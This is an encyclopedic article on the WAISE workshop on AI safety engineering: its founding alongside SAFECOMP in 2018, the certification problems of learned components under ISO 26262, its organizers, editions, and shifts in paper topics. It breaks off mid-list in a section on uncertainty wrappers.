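# The WAISE workshop on AI safety engineering: its organizers and history since 2018

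## What is WAISE, and why was it founded?

WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, is a one-day meeting on how to build artificial intelligence (AI) into machines that can hurt people, and how to show that these machines are safe enough before they are used. It first met in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018 and has met every September since, always alongside SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. For 2026, SAFECOMP listed the ninth edition as one of eight parallel workshops in Valencia on 22 September.

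WAISE deals with safety-critical systems (those whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage) that contain a learned component. Such a component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote. A typical example is the software in a car that decides from camera images whether a pedestrian is ahead. The workshop brings together safety engineers and machine-learning researchers. Safety engineers find the hazards in a system, reduce the risk and give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Machine-learning researchers know how the learned component came to behave as it does.

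### SAFECOMP and its workshop day

The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded SAFECOMP in 1979, long before the present interest in AI, through its Technical Committee 7 on Reliability, Safety and Security (EWICS TC7), and the committee was still supporting the conference when WAISE began, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018). The first SAFECOMP took place in Stuttgart. The 2025 conference, in Stockholm, drew around 200 people from over 20 countries, according to its host university, KTH (2025).

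The main conference runs for three days in a single track and is fairly selective. In 2018 the programme committee accepted 20 of 63 submissions. The workshops run in parallel on the day before, each with its own organizers and reviewers. Springer publishes all the workshop papers in one volume of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series, separate from the conference proceedings. Its guidelines require at least three independent reviewers for each workshop paper. But the workshop organizers encouraged authors to submit work in progress and potentially controversial ideas, and in 2018 they accepted 49 of 73 papers. A WAISE paper has therefore passed peer review, though by different criteria from a SAFECOMP paper, and it may be the first statement of an idea rather than a finished result.

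WAISE was one of two new workshops that year, and it devoted a full day to AI safety engineering. Some safety engineers were already working on the subject. ASSURE, an older workshop on safety arguments, included a paper the same day on uncertainty in systems based on machine learning, and the main conference included one on validating a learned function for automated driving.

### How engineers justify conventional software

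ISO 26262 is the prominent safety standard for software in cars, and its approach resembles that used in aeronautics, railways and nuclear power. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through the standard requirement by requirement in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a few weeks before the first WAISE, where they also had a paper. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and safety work under it begins with hazards, which are events or system states that can cause a crash.

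In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians, in a driving simulator and published it with all its safety documents. Their analysis found two kinds of hazard. The car may miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The car may also brake when it should not ("ghost braking"), which can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

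Engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on particular hardware and software. ISO 26262 grades the risk from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour, and each requirement inherits the grade of its safety goal. Development follows the V model. On the left side of the V, engineers check each design step against the specification from the previous step. On the right side, they test single units of code, then units working together, then the whole. The standard includes 83 software methods, from coding guidelines to measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised.

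The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ("Assurance case" is the broader term for such arguments about any property.) It sets out the hazards, the goals, how the requirements follow from the goals, and the results of checks and tests. It also includes arguments that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. An assessor can trace a piece of the software back to the hazard it guards against. Certification is the formal decision, by a regulator or an independent assessor, that the system meets the required standard. The idea of a safety case has recently reached developers of the most capable general AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" that it is building towards, and acknowledged that it is hard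 to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

The conventional scheme assumes that software developed with enough rigour will have few enough faults. Most of the evidence is therefore about how people developed the software, and the scheme does not rely on measuring how often the software is wrong.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

If the part of the car that recognizes pedestrians is a neural network trained on images, engineers can still trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" up to the hazard of hitting one, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. But the V model assumes a complete specification at every level, and at the next level down nobody has one for "pedestrian". There is evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly, and that people need examples as well. Engineers can write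 partial specifications. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and a filter built on that fact can remove some false alarms.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, eight days before the call for the first WAISE went out, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the death in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path, as Fortune (2019) reported from the Board's findings. The system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's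 *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The crash suggests that "pedestrian" is harder to define than it looks, but it is not really evidence against training as a method, because programmers can leave the same kind of gap in hand-written rules.

Developers have a training set in place of the missing specification, but it is not an adequate substitute. A specification covers every input of a given kind, including infinitely many that nobody has seen, while a training set covers only the examples in it. Those examples may not represent what the car will meet, and even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations, because those are often rare. Agreement with the training examples is not a check on the network either, because training fits the network to those examples, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Retraining,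 even on the same data, can produce a network with a very different internal structure, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

Much of the ISO 26262 standard assumes that a reviewer can read a program's logic, but a neural network has no readable logic. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the standard's techniques for single software units do not apply to learned components at all. For instance, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes is meaningless for a network.

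In the later report, Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the effect of each obstacle separately. They checked whether each verification method (a check of a design against its specification) and each testing method still works when the specification is missing, or when the implementation is unreadable. They gave a method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if the standard highly recommends it, calculated the share of the total weight held by methods that still work, and averaged that share over the four risk grades.

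| Situation | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

These scores weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, not by how many faults each would catch, so they are a rough guide. They also treat the two obstacles separately, although a neural pedestrian detector has both.

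Showing that the system is safe then depends heavily on testing. But a test gives an error rate only for images like the test images, and conditions on the road can drift away from those in the training data. Even if the estimate is correct, it applies to an infinite run of cases, and a particular car may have a higher error rate over the finite number it meets.

The requirements for SMIRK show how safety requirements change under these conditions. Once the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and it may miss at most 7% of those within 50 metres. In 99% of half-second video sequences, each five frames long, it may miss a given pedestrian in no more than one frame. Borg and colleagues also required it to reject false alarms caused by input that does not resemble the training data, and built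 a monitor called a safety cage to do this. The designers therefore accept from the start that the detector will sometimes be wrong. They have to argue instead that the car as a whole can tolerate those errors, and conventional software standards give little help with that.

Salay and colleagues would still allow learned components in such systems, because engineers use learning largely for functions that nobody can fully specify. They advised requiring conventional programming wherever a complete specification is possible. Elsewhere, they would safeguard the network with partial specifications, requirements on the training data and other protections, such as a second recognizer trained on different data, whose disagreement with the first signals a possible error. They advised against using a single network to steer the car directly from raw sensor data, because it has no separate parts to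 assess.

Borg and colleagues later showed that a team can complete a safety argument for one learned component. The argument for their system, SMIRK, required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, even though it covered only a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions in simulation. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### The reasons in the 2018 call

Alexander (2018), one of the four organizers of WAISE, posted the workshop's *Call for Papers* to a mailing list for safety engineers on 26 March 2018. Its argument is broader and less detailed than the one about ISO 26262. For machines that operate close to people or work with them, the organizers wrote, "current safety engineering and legal mechanisms need to be revisited", so that people and their property are not harmed and the benefits outweigh the unintended consequences. They wanted research, engineering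 and regulation to settle who is liable when, for example, an autonomous car has an accident, and whether a system complies with ethical standards.

They also thought that work on AI safety was spread too far apart, with pure moral philosophy at one end and pure engineering at the other. They believed that safe machines would require combining philosophy and theoretical science with applied science and engineering. The workshop was to cover how to create, test, deploy, operate and evolve safe systems, as well as strategic, ethical and policy questions.

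Their points about the technology were closer to the certification problem. They observed that machine learning was replacing system modelling and programming, that the statistical models it produces are opaque, and that people were dropping out of the control loop. They considered the combination of autonomy and opacity particularly hard to handle in safety-critical uses, such as autonomous vehicles, personal care and assistive robots, and industrial robots that work alongside people. They did not mention the missing specification, which is a major concern in the analysis of ISO 26262.

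The call for papers was correspondingly broad. The organizers invited people working in AI, safety engineering, ethics, robotics, standardization and certification, along with specialists in safety-critical systems and cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical processes). They also invited people from the automotive, healthcare, manufacturing, agriculture, aerospace, critical infrastructure and retail industries. The first programme covered some of this range, with talks on moral responsibility for autonomous systems on the same day as talks on monitoring training data. The organizers gave no reason for choosing SAFECOMP as the host.

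### SafeAI and AISafety

Within months, some of the same people were taking the subject to AI researchers at their own conferences. Huascar Espinoza, a WAISE founder, also helped organize SafeAI, which first met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 with the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The third workshop, AISafety, belongs to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In 2024 it met in Jeju, South Korea, and accepted 8 of 11 submissions (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, 2024). Espinoza was an organizer there too, with another WAISE founder, Andreas Theodorou.

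The three workshops overlap heavily in subject. The SafeAI organizers repeated many of the topics from the WAISE call, some word for word, and added the safety of artificial general intelligence and whether people can correct or interrupt a system. Certification also came up at the AI conferences. One of the two keynotes at AISafety in 2024 was about aviation regulation and went through a certification case from start to finish.

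The host conference mainly affects who is likely to attend. Someone who stays on for SAFECOMP after WAISE spends the next three days with people who work on fault tolerance, railway signalling and automotive standards. At AAAI or IJCAI, they would be among AI researchers, most of whom have never had to satisfy an assessor. An author at WAISE can assume the audience knows what a safety case is but may have to explain reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The reverse is probably true at AAAI and IJCAI.

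SAFECOMP is not, however, a gathering of practising certifiers. In *CFP*, a message to the same mailing list two years before the first WAISE, Bologna (2016) recalled that he and the other founders had wanted industry and academia to discuss real problems together, and regretted that academics had come to predominate on the programme committee. He was agreeing with Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher with experience of both industry and academia. Ladkin had complained that, with a few notable exceptions, the people who write assurance cases for real systems are not academics, and that academics have little experience of writing them.

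## Who has organized WAISE, and how has the leadership changed?

Ladkin's complaint about academics fits the earliest WAISE committees better than the later ones. WAISE's calls for papers list nine organizers across five editions (2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024). One of the four founders worked for a company. None of the organizers did in 2019, but three of the five did in 2020. The table gives each organizer's employer at the time. "Steering" marks members of the steering committee, senior advisers who do not run the edition.

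| Organizer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huáscar Espinoza | CEA LIST | steering | steering | – | – |
| Rob Alexander | York | steering | steering | – | – |
| Andreas Theodorou | Bath | Umeå | – | – | – |
| Orlando Avila-García | Atos | – | Atos | Arquimea | Arquimea |
| Guillaume Charpiat | – | INRIA | – | – | – |
| Zakaria Chihani | – | CEA LIST | CEA LIST | CEA LIST | CEA LIST |
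| Simos Gerasimou | – | York | York | York | York |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | – | – | Lockheed Martin | Lockheed Martin | Lockheed Martin |
| Chih-Hong Cheng | – | – | DENSO | Fraunhofer IKS | Chalmers |

The organizers of a SAFECOMP workshop must first propose it to the conference. For 2026, SAFECOMP asked for a proposal of two or three pages with short biographies of the main chairs, a tentative list of reviewers and, for an existing workshop, its history. The organizers then issue the call, manage the reviews and set the programme, all fairly quickly. WAISE's organizers left 13 days between the submission deadline and the decisions in 2018, and the schedule in their *Call for Contributions* for 2024 allowed 26.

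### From the founders to a settled group

Espinoza seems to have led the first edition. His name comes first on a list that is not alphabetical, and when the organizers asked their reviewers to pass the call on, they gave his address for questions. One of those reviewers, Faria, forwarded the request to the mailing list where Alexander had posted the call ten days earlier (*WAISE 2018*, 2018).

By 2019 Espinoza and Alexander had both moved to the steering committee. Their respective colleagues, Chihani from CEA LIST and Gerasimou from York, had joined the organizers, along with Charpiat from INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Theodorou, who had moved from Bath to Umeå in Sweden, was the only founder who remained an organizer. The organizers gave no reason for the change. Their call lists only a shared e-mail address, so it does not show who was in charge.

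Theodorou and Charpiat left the committee after that edition, although Charpiat remained a reviewer. Avila-García returned after a year away, and Castillo-Effen and Cheng joined. WAISE listed the resulting five members for 2020, and the same names appear in its *Call for Contributions* (2022) and its call for 2024. The committee replaced three of its four members in its second year and then had the same membership in at least three editions.

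No call names a chair. The 2020 list is alphabetical, which puts Gerasimou last. In 2022 and 2024, he is listed first and the other four follow alphabetically, which suggests that he was leading the group by then.

No committee list has been found for 2021, 2023, 2025 or 2026. SAFECOMP announced WAISE among its workshops for 2023 and 2026 without naming the organizers. Gerasimou was one of five editors, with Habli, Sujan and others, of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2021 Workshops* (2021), but that book covers five workshops, so his editorship does not show that he ran WAISE that year. The five people who served before and after 2021 and 2023 may also have served in those years, but that is a guess.

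### The organizers' backgrounds

Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, the digital-systems institute of the CEA, France's public research body for atomic and alternative energy. He was still there for the 2021 edition of SafeAI, the workshop at the AAAI conference, according to SafeAI's *Organizing Committee*. SafeAI's call for the 2022 edition listed his employer as the ECSEL Joint Undertaking in Belgium, a partnership through which the European Union, its member states and industry fund electronics research. He was later at its successor, the Key Digital Technologies (KDT) Joint Undertaking, according to SafeAI's *Committees*.

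Espinoza may have stopped organizing WAISE because he had no time to organize a third workshop, though he could still advise one. He was among the organizers of both SafeAI and AISafety, the workshop at the IJCAI conference, when they began in 2019. His new job was not the reason, because he started it about two years after he stopped organizing WAISE.

Alexander is a safety engineer. In 2018 he was a lecturer in high integrity systems engineering, the engineering of systems whose failure would have severe consequences. His main research is on automated testing, with a particular interest in validating the safety of autonomous robots, according to the University of York's *Our team* page. He also studies the use of simulation to analyse hazards.

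Gerasimou comes from the same research group. He took his master's degree and doctorate at York, then worked there as a research associate in high-integrity systems engineering, according to the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software. He became a lecturer in 2019, the year he first organized WAISE, and a senior lecturer in 2023, according to the University of York's page *Dr Simos Gerasimou*. He works on trustworthy software for autonomous systems, using methods such as testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification).

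Chihani also works on formal methods, applying them to AI, and has been at CEA LIST throughout. Charpiat is a machine-learning researcher. Theodorou works on the transparency and governance of AI, so his work was closer than Alexander's to the ethical half of the first call for papers.

The other three came to WAISE from companies. Avila-García worked for the Spanish branch of Atos, an IT services company, and by 2022 had moved to the research centre of Arquimea, a Spanish technology company. He is the only founder in the group that ran the later editions. Castillo-Effen has worked at Lockheed Martin, the American aerospace and defence company, the whole time he has organized WAISE. He also had a position paper, "The Knowledge Representation Gap in Assurance", at the main conference in 2026, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Scientific Program*.

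Cheng has changed jobs most often. In 2020 he worked in Germany for DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts. By 2022 he was at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for applied research, and by 2024 at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. His move out of industry accounts for part of the decline in company employees on the committee after 2020.

Espinoza also published a paper at the workshop in 2021, as did Cheng in 2022 and Chihani in 2023. Reviewing is single-blind, meaning that reviewers know who wrote each paper, and WAISE does not explain in its calls how the committee handles submissions from its own members. Cheng was an organizer in the year of his paper, but the lists for 2021 and 2023 are missing, so it is unclear whether Espinoza and Chihani were too. Organizers of small workshops often publish in them, and this does not suggest anything improper, but their papers are weaker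 evidence of outside interest in WAISE than papers by people unconnected to it.

### The advisers and the reviewers

Most members of the first steering committee came from AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Mark Nitzberg came from the same centre. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville writes about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University is a roboticist, and Nozha Boujemaa came from INRIA and the DATAIA Institute, a French centre for data science and AI. The only member who was mainly a safety engineer was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on the safety of self-driving cars.

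This makes sense for a new workshop that wanted AI researchers to come to a safety engineering conference. Safety engineers already attended SAFECOMP, and Russell's name would mean more to an AI researcher than Alexander's. The list is good evidence of the audience the founders hoped for, but little evidence of who did the work.

In 2019 Yampolskiy, Boujemaa and Nitzberg left the steering committee. Alexander, Espinoza and Virginia Dignum replaced them, while Russell, Chatila and Koopman stayed. Dignum works on responsible AI at Umeå, where Theodorou had just moved. The committee still had six members, but two of them had now run the workshop. Of the three members who worked on controlling very advanced AI, only Russell remained. WAISE's 2020 announcement listed Boujemaa again, bringing the committee to seven members.

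That announcement also names the 34 members of the programme committee, who review the papers. Alexander and Koopman are the only steering members among them, so those two had a definite job in 2020. The announcement does not show how much advice, if any, Russell and the other four steering members gave in private.

The 2022 and 2024 calls do not list a steering committee. WAISE may have dissolved it, but the short version of the 2020 call does not list one either, even though the committee existed that year.

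The 2020 reviewers were much closer to industry than the advisers. Ten of the 34 worked for companies, including Bosch, BMW, Nvidia and Argo AI, which was developing self-driving cars. Two more came from the British defence ministry's laboratory. Reviewer Philippa Ryan was at Adelard, a British consultancy that specializes in safety cases. Borg and Salay, who had both worked on how to certify learned components in cars, were also reviewers.

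Some organizers' affiliations have changed from industry to academia, though. Ryan later appears on a SafeAI committee as a member of the University of York. Simon Burton was at Bosch in 2020 but chaired a SAFECOMP session on the safety of AI-based systems in 2026 as a member of York. A count of affiliations in a single year could therefore miss their industrial experience.

### The people shared with SafeAI and AISafety

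Espinoza, Theodorou and Castillo-Effen have each helped to organize WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety, though not always in the same years. Espinoza started with WAISE and then gave most of his effort to the other two. He was first on SafeAI's list of organizers in 2020 and 2021. He was also first among the editors of the AISafety proceedings from 2019 to 2021, according to the entry *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. From 2022, around the time he changed jobs, he was further down both lists. He was still an editor for AISafety in 2023, but at SafeAI he later moved to the programme committee.

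Castillo-Effen is the clearest case of someone running WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety at the same time. In 2020 he was an organizer of WAISE and SafeAI and an editor for AISafety. In 2022 he was still an organizer of WAISE, and he edited the proceedings of the other two. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* confirms this for SafeAI. He later joined SafeAI's steering committee.

Theodorou took longer to move to AISafety. He became an organizer of SafeAI after leaving the WAISE committee, and by 2023 he was also involved in AISafety. All three people co-wrote the summary of that year's AISafety, *The IJCAI-23 joint workshop on artificial intelligence safety and safe reinforcement learning* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues).

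WAISE and SafeAI also shared advisers and reviewers. Russell, Chatila, Yampolskiy and Nitzberg, four of WAISE's six original advisers, were on SafeAI's programme committee in 2020 and 2021. Yampolskiy and Nitzberg had left WAISE's steering committee in 2019. José Hernández-Orallo and Xiaowei Huang, both organizers of SafeAI, reviewed for WAISE in 2020. Eight more of that year's WAISE reviewers appear on SafeAI's later programme committee, and so does Gerasimou.

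Given this much overlap, it is unsurprising that the WAISE and SafeAI calls share wording. When the three workshops agree about which problems matter, they are not reaching that view independently.

Nobody appears on all five of the known WAISE organizing committees. Chihani, Gerasimou and Avila-García come closest, with four each. By contrast, Huang has co-chaired both SafeAI and AISafety every year since 2019, according to the University of Liverpool, where he works.

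Every known WAISE organizing committee has had one member from CEA LIST and one from York, first Espinoza and Alexander, then Chihani and Gerasimou. The same two institutions are prominent in the other workshops. When Espinoza moved down the lists at SafeAI and AISafety in 2022, Gabriel Pedroza, also of CEA LIST, took first place on both. John McDermid of York was an organizer of SafeAI from 2020 to 2022 and an editor for AISafety from 2020 to 2023.

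York also held WAISE's host conference, SAFECOMP, in 2021, with McDermid as general chair and Ibrahim Habli as one of the two programme chairs (University of York, 2020). McDermid directed the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, where Habli also worked. The conference theme that year was safe interaction between people and robots or autonomous systems, so the main conference had taken up the subject that WAISE brought to its workshop day in 2018.

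## How have the editions, the proceedings and the scope changed?

Of the WAISE editions with a known list of papers, the first was the largest, with 17, and the 2022 edition in Munich was the smallest, with seven. The table lists each year's workshops volume by its number in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS) series. The paper counts exclude introductions and come from contents lists, mostly in the dblp bibliography.

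| Edition | Date | Place | LNCS volume | WAISE papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 September 2018 | Västerås | 11094 | 17 |
| 2nd | 10 September 2019 | Turku | 11699 | 13 |
| 3rd | 15 September 2020 | Lisbon (online) | 12235 | 11 |
| 4th | 7 September 2021 | York (online) | 12853 | 10 |
| 5th | 6 September 2022 | Munich | 13415 | 7 |
| 6th | 19 September 2023 | Toulouse | 14182 | 12 |
| 7th | 17 September 2024 | Florence | 14989 | 11 |
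| 8th | 9 September 2025 | Stockholm | 15955 | 9 |
| 9th | 22 September 2026 | Valencia | not found | not found |

WAISE had announced a hotel in Lisbon for 2020 before that edition moved online. In 2022, authors could travel to Munich or present remotely. For 2026, SafeComp told authors in its *Proceedings* (2026) that Springer would again publish a workshops volume, but neither the volume's number nor a list of the WAISE papers has been found.

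WAISE started as the biggest workshop at SAFECOMP, with 17 of the 49 papers in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018) and 13 of the 34 in dblp's *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019* (2019). It was still the biggest in dblp's *43rd SAFECOMP Workshops 2024* (2024), with 11 of 36. In 2025 it had nine papers, one fewer than DECSoS, a much older workshop on embedded systems, according to the bibliography site researchr (2025).

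The drop in the number of papers is nearly all in short papers. Judging by page numbers, the 2018 edition had eight long papers (12 pages or more) and nine short ones (six to eight pages). There were seven long and six short papers in 2019, seven long and four short in 2024, and nine long and no short ones in 2025. The organizers had encouraged position papers and unfinished work, which suit the short format, and WAISE may now attract less of both. SAFECOMP's main conference may have drawn some of these authors away. Its 2026 programme had 30 position papers, including one co-written by Michael Kläs, who had short papers at WAISE in 2018 and 2019.

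### How a paper gets in

In 2018 Alexander and the other organizers invited full papers of up to 12 pages, position papers of up to five, and proposals for talks. The limit for position papers rose to six pages in 2019. By 2022 WAISE also accepted doctoral papers, in which a PhD student describes their dissertation research as sole author. In 2024 the page limits included references, and doctoral papers could be up to eight pages. Published papers are often a little longer than the limits, but one in the 2025 volume, on protecting language models against "jailbreaking" (using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards), is 29 pages long.

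Each paper goes to at least three reviewers. Reviewing is single-blind. In 2019 WAISE also accepted anonymized submissions, but the 2022 and 2024 calls do not include that option.

Authors have little time to revise their papers between the decision and the final version: 14 days in 2018, 10 in 2019, 16 in 2022 and 10 in 2024. That is enough to clarify an argument or correct a mistake, but rarely enough to run a new experiment. The proceedings can also come out before the workshop, too early for the discussion there to improve the published papers. Springer published the 2025 volume on 22 August, 18 days before the meeting in Stockholm.

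The proceedings don't seem to include the talk proposals, which could be at most two pages long. The shortest WAISE paper in the 2018, 2019, 2024 and 2025 volumes is six pages. The workshop day may therefore have included more talks than the table suggests.

Most of the volumes' editors come from SAFECOMP, not WAISE. Erwin Schoitsch and Friedemann Bitsch helped edit the volumes for 2018, 2019, 2024 and 2025, as well as Guiochet, Tonetta and colleagues' *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2023 Workshops* (2023). Schoitsch was also a contact for 2026 workshop proposals. Gerasimou is the only WAISE organizer known to have edited a volume, in 2021.

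### Why WAISE's acceptance rate is unknown

The available submission figures combine all of a year's workshops. There were 73 submissions in 2018, 27 in 2022, 64 in 2024 and 61 in 2025. The workshops accepted 36 of the 64 submissions in 2024 (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops*) and 43 of the 61 in 2025 (Törngren, Gallina and colleagues, 2025, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*), although researchr lists only 41 papers for 2025.

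WAISE accepted 11 papers in 2024, and the workshops together rejected 28 submissions. WAISE's own acceptance rate was therefore between 28% (11 of 39), if all the rejected submissions were meant for it, and 100%, if none were.

In 2022, all the workshops together received little more than a third as many submissions as in 2018, so WAISE's low count of seven papers that year probably does not reflect a loss of interest in AI safety in particular. The count recovered to 12 the next year.

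### What the calls asked for

The 2018 call listed 29 topics, and the new committee had removed six of them by 2019:

- value alignment, or making a system's values match those of people
- the related problem of aligning its goals
- the loss of values a system has already learned
- the weaponization of AI
- the trolley problem, in which every available choice harms someone
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that do too much, or work too difficult, for anyone to check it all

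The committee added only one topic: how a system that learns by trial and error can try new actions safely. It also moved safety standards and certification from 25th to first on the list. The organizers did not explain the changes. A lack of papers cannot be the whole reason, because the 2018 edition included papers on autonomous weapons and human values.

The list then changed slowly. By 2022 WAISE had added shared autonomy and teamwork between people and autonomous systems. The 2018 and 2019 calls had opened with the founders' argument that safe machines need philosophy as well as engineering, but the 2022 call did not include it.

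The 2024 list brought back scalable oversight and added formal methods and generative AI, including large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind chatbots). WAISE asked specifically for work on using these models as tools to engineer safety-critical systems, which is different from making the models themselves safe. The list no longer included avoiding negative side effects or the safety of human-machine interaction, although the introduction to the call still mentioned the latter.

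All four calls for papers, for 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024, listed ethically aligned design, machine-readable ethical rules, accountability and liability, and algorithmic bias as topics. The early cuts removed some of the topics furthest from ordinary engineering but kept these ethical ones.

### What authors wrote about

The workshop's papers changed more than its calls for papers did. Judging by their titles, about five of the 17 papers in 2018 concern ethics, human values or general AI (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks). They deal with moral responsibility for autonomous systems, a "moral machine" for autonomous weapons, the neuropsychology of human values, a "psychopathological" approach to general AI and, as a borderline case, explaining a software agent's plans by what it values.

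| Edition | WAISE papers | Ethics, human values or general AI | Road vehicles | Generative AI or language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2019 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

None of the seven titles in 2022 concerned ethics, human values or general AI either. Extending the count to 2026 would require a list of papers. Titles are also a crude measure, since a technical paper may discuss ethics at length without naming it in the title.

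The only such paper in 2019 was "The Moral Machine: Is It Moral?" Its title refers to an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, a version of the trolley problem, which the organizers had just dropped from the call. The 2025 paper, by Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues, has a narrower subject. It examines the performance and ethical implications of missing data in a system that predicts which other illnesses people with diabetes will have. It treats ethics as one part of assessing a particular medical tool, which makes it much closer to safety engineering than the 2018 papers on human values or general AI.

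People close to the workshop also helped write much of the first edition's work on ethics. Yampolskiy, who was on the steering committee, co-wrote the paper on general AI. Dignum, who joined that committee the next year, co-wrote two others, and Habli, from Alexander's university, co-wrote a fourth.

The calls continued to invite work on ethics, so either authors stopped submitting it or reviewers rejected it. Nobody has published a breakdown of WAISE's submissions by subject, so it is impossible to tell which. Authors could also submit to SafeAI, which was open to papers on general AI from early 2019.

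The workshop also became less focused on cars. Six titles in 2018 concerned driving or road vehicles, compared with one in 2024, on detecting pedestrians, and one in 2025, on vehicle control. Other titles from those two years mention an inspection drone, railways, robots and web development. The later editions came closer to covering the range of industries in the first call, though with few papers from any one industry.

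Six of the 20 papers in 2024 and 2025 involve generative AI or language models. Three use a model as a tool to help recognize inputs unlike the training data, find unsafe interactions between a vehicle's functions, or build fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one). The other three treat the model or its output as the source of risk. One is about attackers planting harmful text in the documents a model consults before it answers, another is about security holes in web code that models write, and the third is the long paper on jailbreaking. These three go beyond the 2024 call, which had asked for papers on using language models in engineering.

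No title in 2024 or 2025 mentions the other two topics added to the list in 2024, formal methods and scalable oversight. A paper on formally verifying a type of learned model had appeared in 2019, five years before WAISE listed formal methods as a topic. The calls are therefore a better guide to what the organizers wanted than to what they received.

### The 2026 workshop day

Seven other workshops ran alongside WAISE in Valencia, including two new ones on AI. ORCAS was about overreliance on AI in safety-critical work. DAIES was about AI in embedded systems, which are computers built into a larger machine. Its call for papers (March 2026) invited work on designing, verifying and certifying such systems when computing resources are limited and responses must arrive on time. It listed cars, trains, aircraft, robots and medical devices among the uses, and many WAISE papers would fit that description.

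*1st International Workshop on Assuring AI-Enabled Distributed Systems in Safety-Critical Domains* (2026) advertised another workshop at the same conference, but SAFECOMP did not include it in the final list.

More workshops also mean a smaller audience for each. The 2025 conference had eight as well, a record according to its organizers' slides, SafeComp's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025). The organizers counted 198 people across the conference and workshops. Even if all of them had come on the workshop day, the workshops would have averaged about 25 people each.

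Authors have long taken work on AI safety to other parts of SAFECOMP, so a smaller WAISE does not mean that the conference has less of it. Ishikawa and Matsuno took their 2018 paper on uncertainty in machine learning to ASSURE, then presented a follow-up with Tokumoto at WAISE the next year. In 2025 a paper analysing the requirements of the European Union's AI regulation went to SASSUR, a workshop on system assurance, even though regulation had been near the top of WAISE's list of topics for years. By 2026 about ten of the 23 full papers at the main conference had AI or machine learning in their titles. One of that year's three keynotes, by Gianpiero Negri of Amazon Robotics, was on the safety of AI in physical machines.

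## What have WAISE papers contributed to assuring machine learning?

Michael Kläs's two short papers at the first two editions began one of WAISE's longest lines of work. Kläs works at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, and his group returned to the workshop in 2020 and 2023. They study a problem that the designers of SMIRK, the emergency braking system, also faced: a model's average error rate does not show whether the model is likely to be wrong at a given moment.

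### Estimating when a model is wrong

In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed an "uncertainty wrapper", separate software that surrounds an existing model and estimates the chance that the model's current output is wrong. The wrapper works with any kind of model because it does not depend on the model's internals. Some models already give a confidence score with each answer, but scores that come from the training data tend to be overconfident.

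The wrapper allows for three sources of error, which Kläs and Vollmer had set out at the first WAISE. The model may be imperfect even in good conditions, the input may be poor (rain, or a dirty lens), or the car may be somewhere the model was never meant to work. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how engineers build one:

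1. They choose factors that the car can measure as it drives, such as rain or distance.
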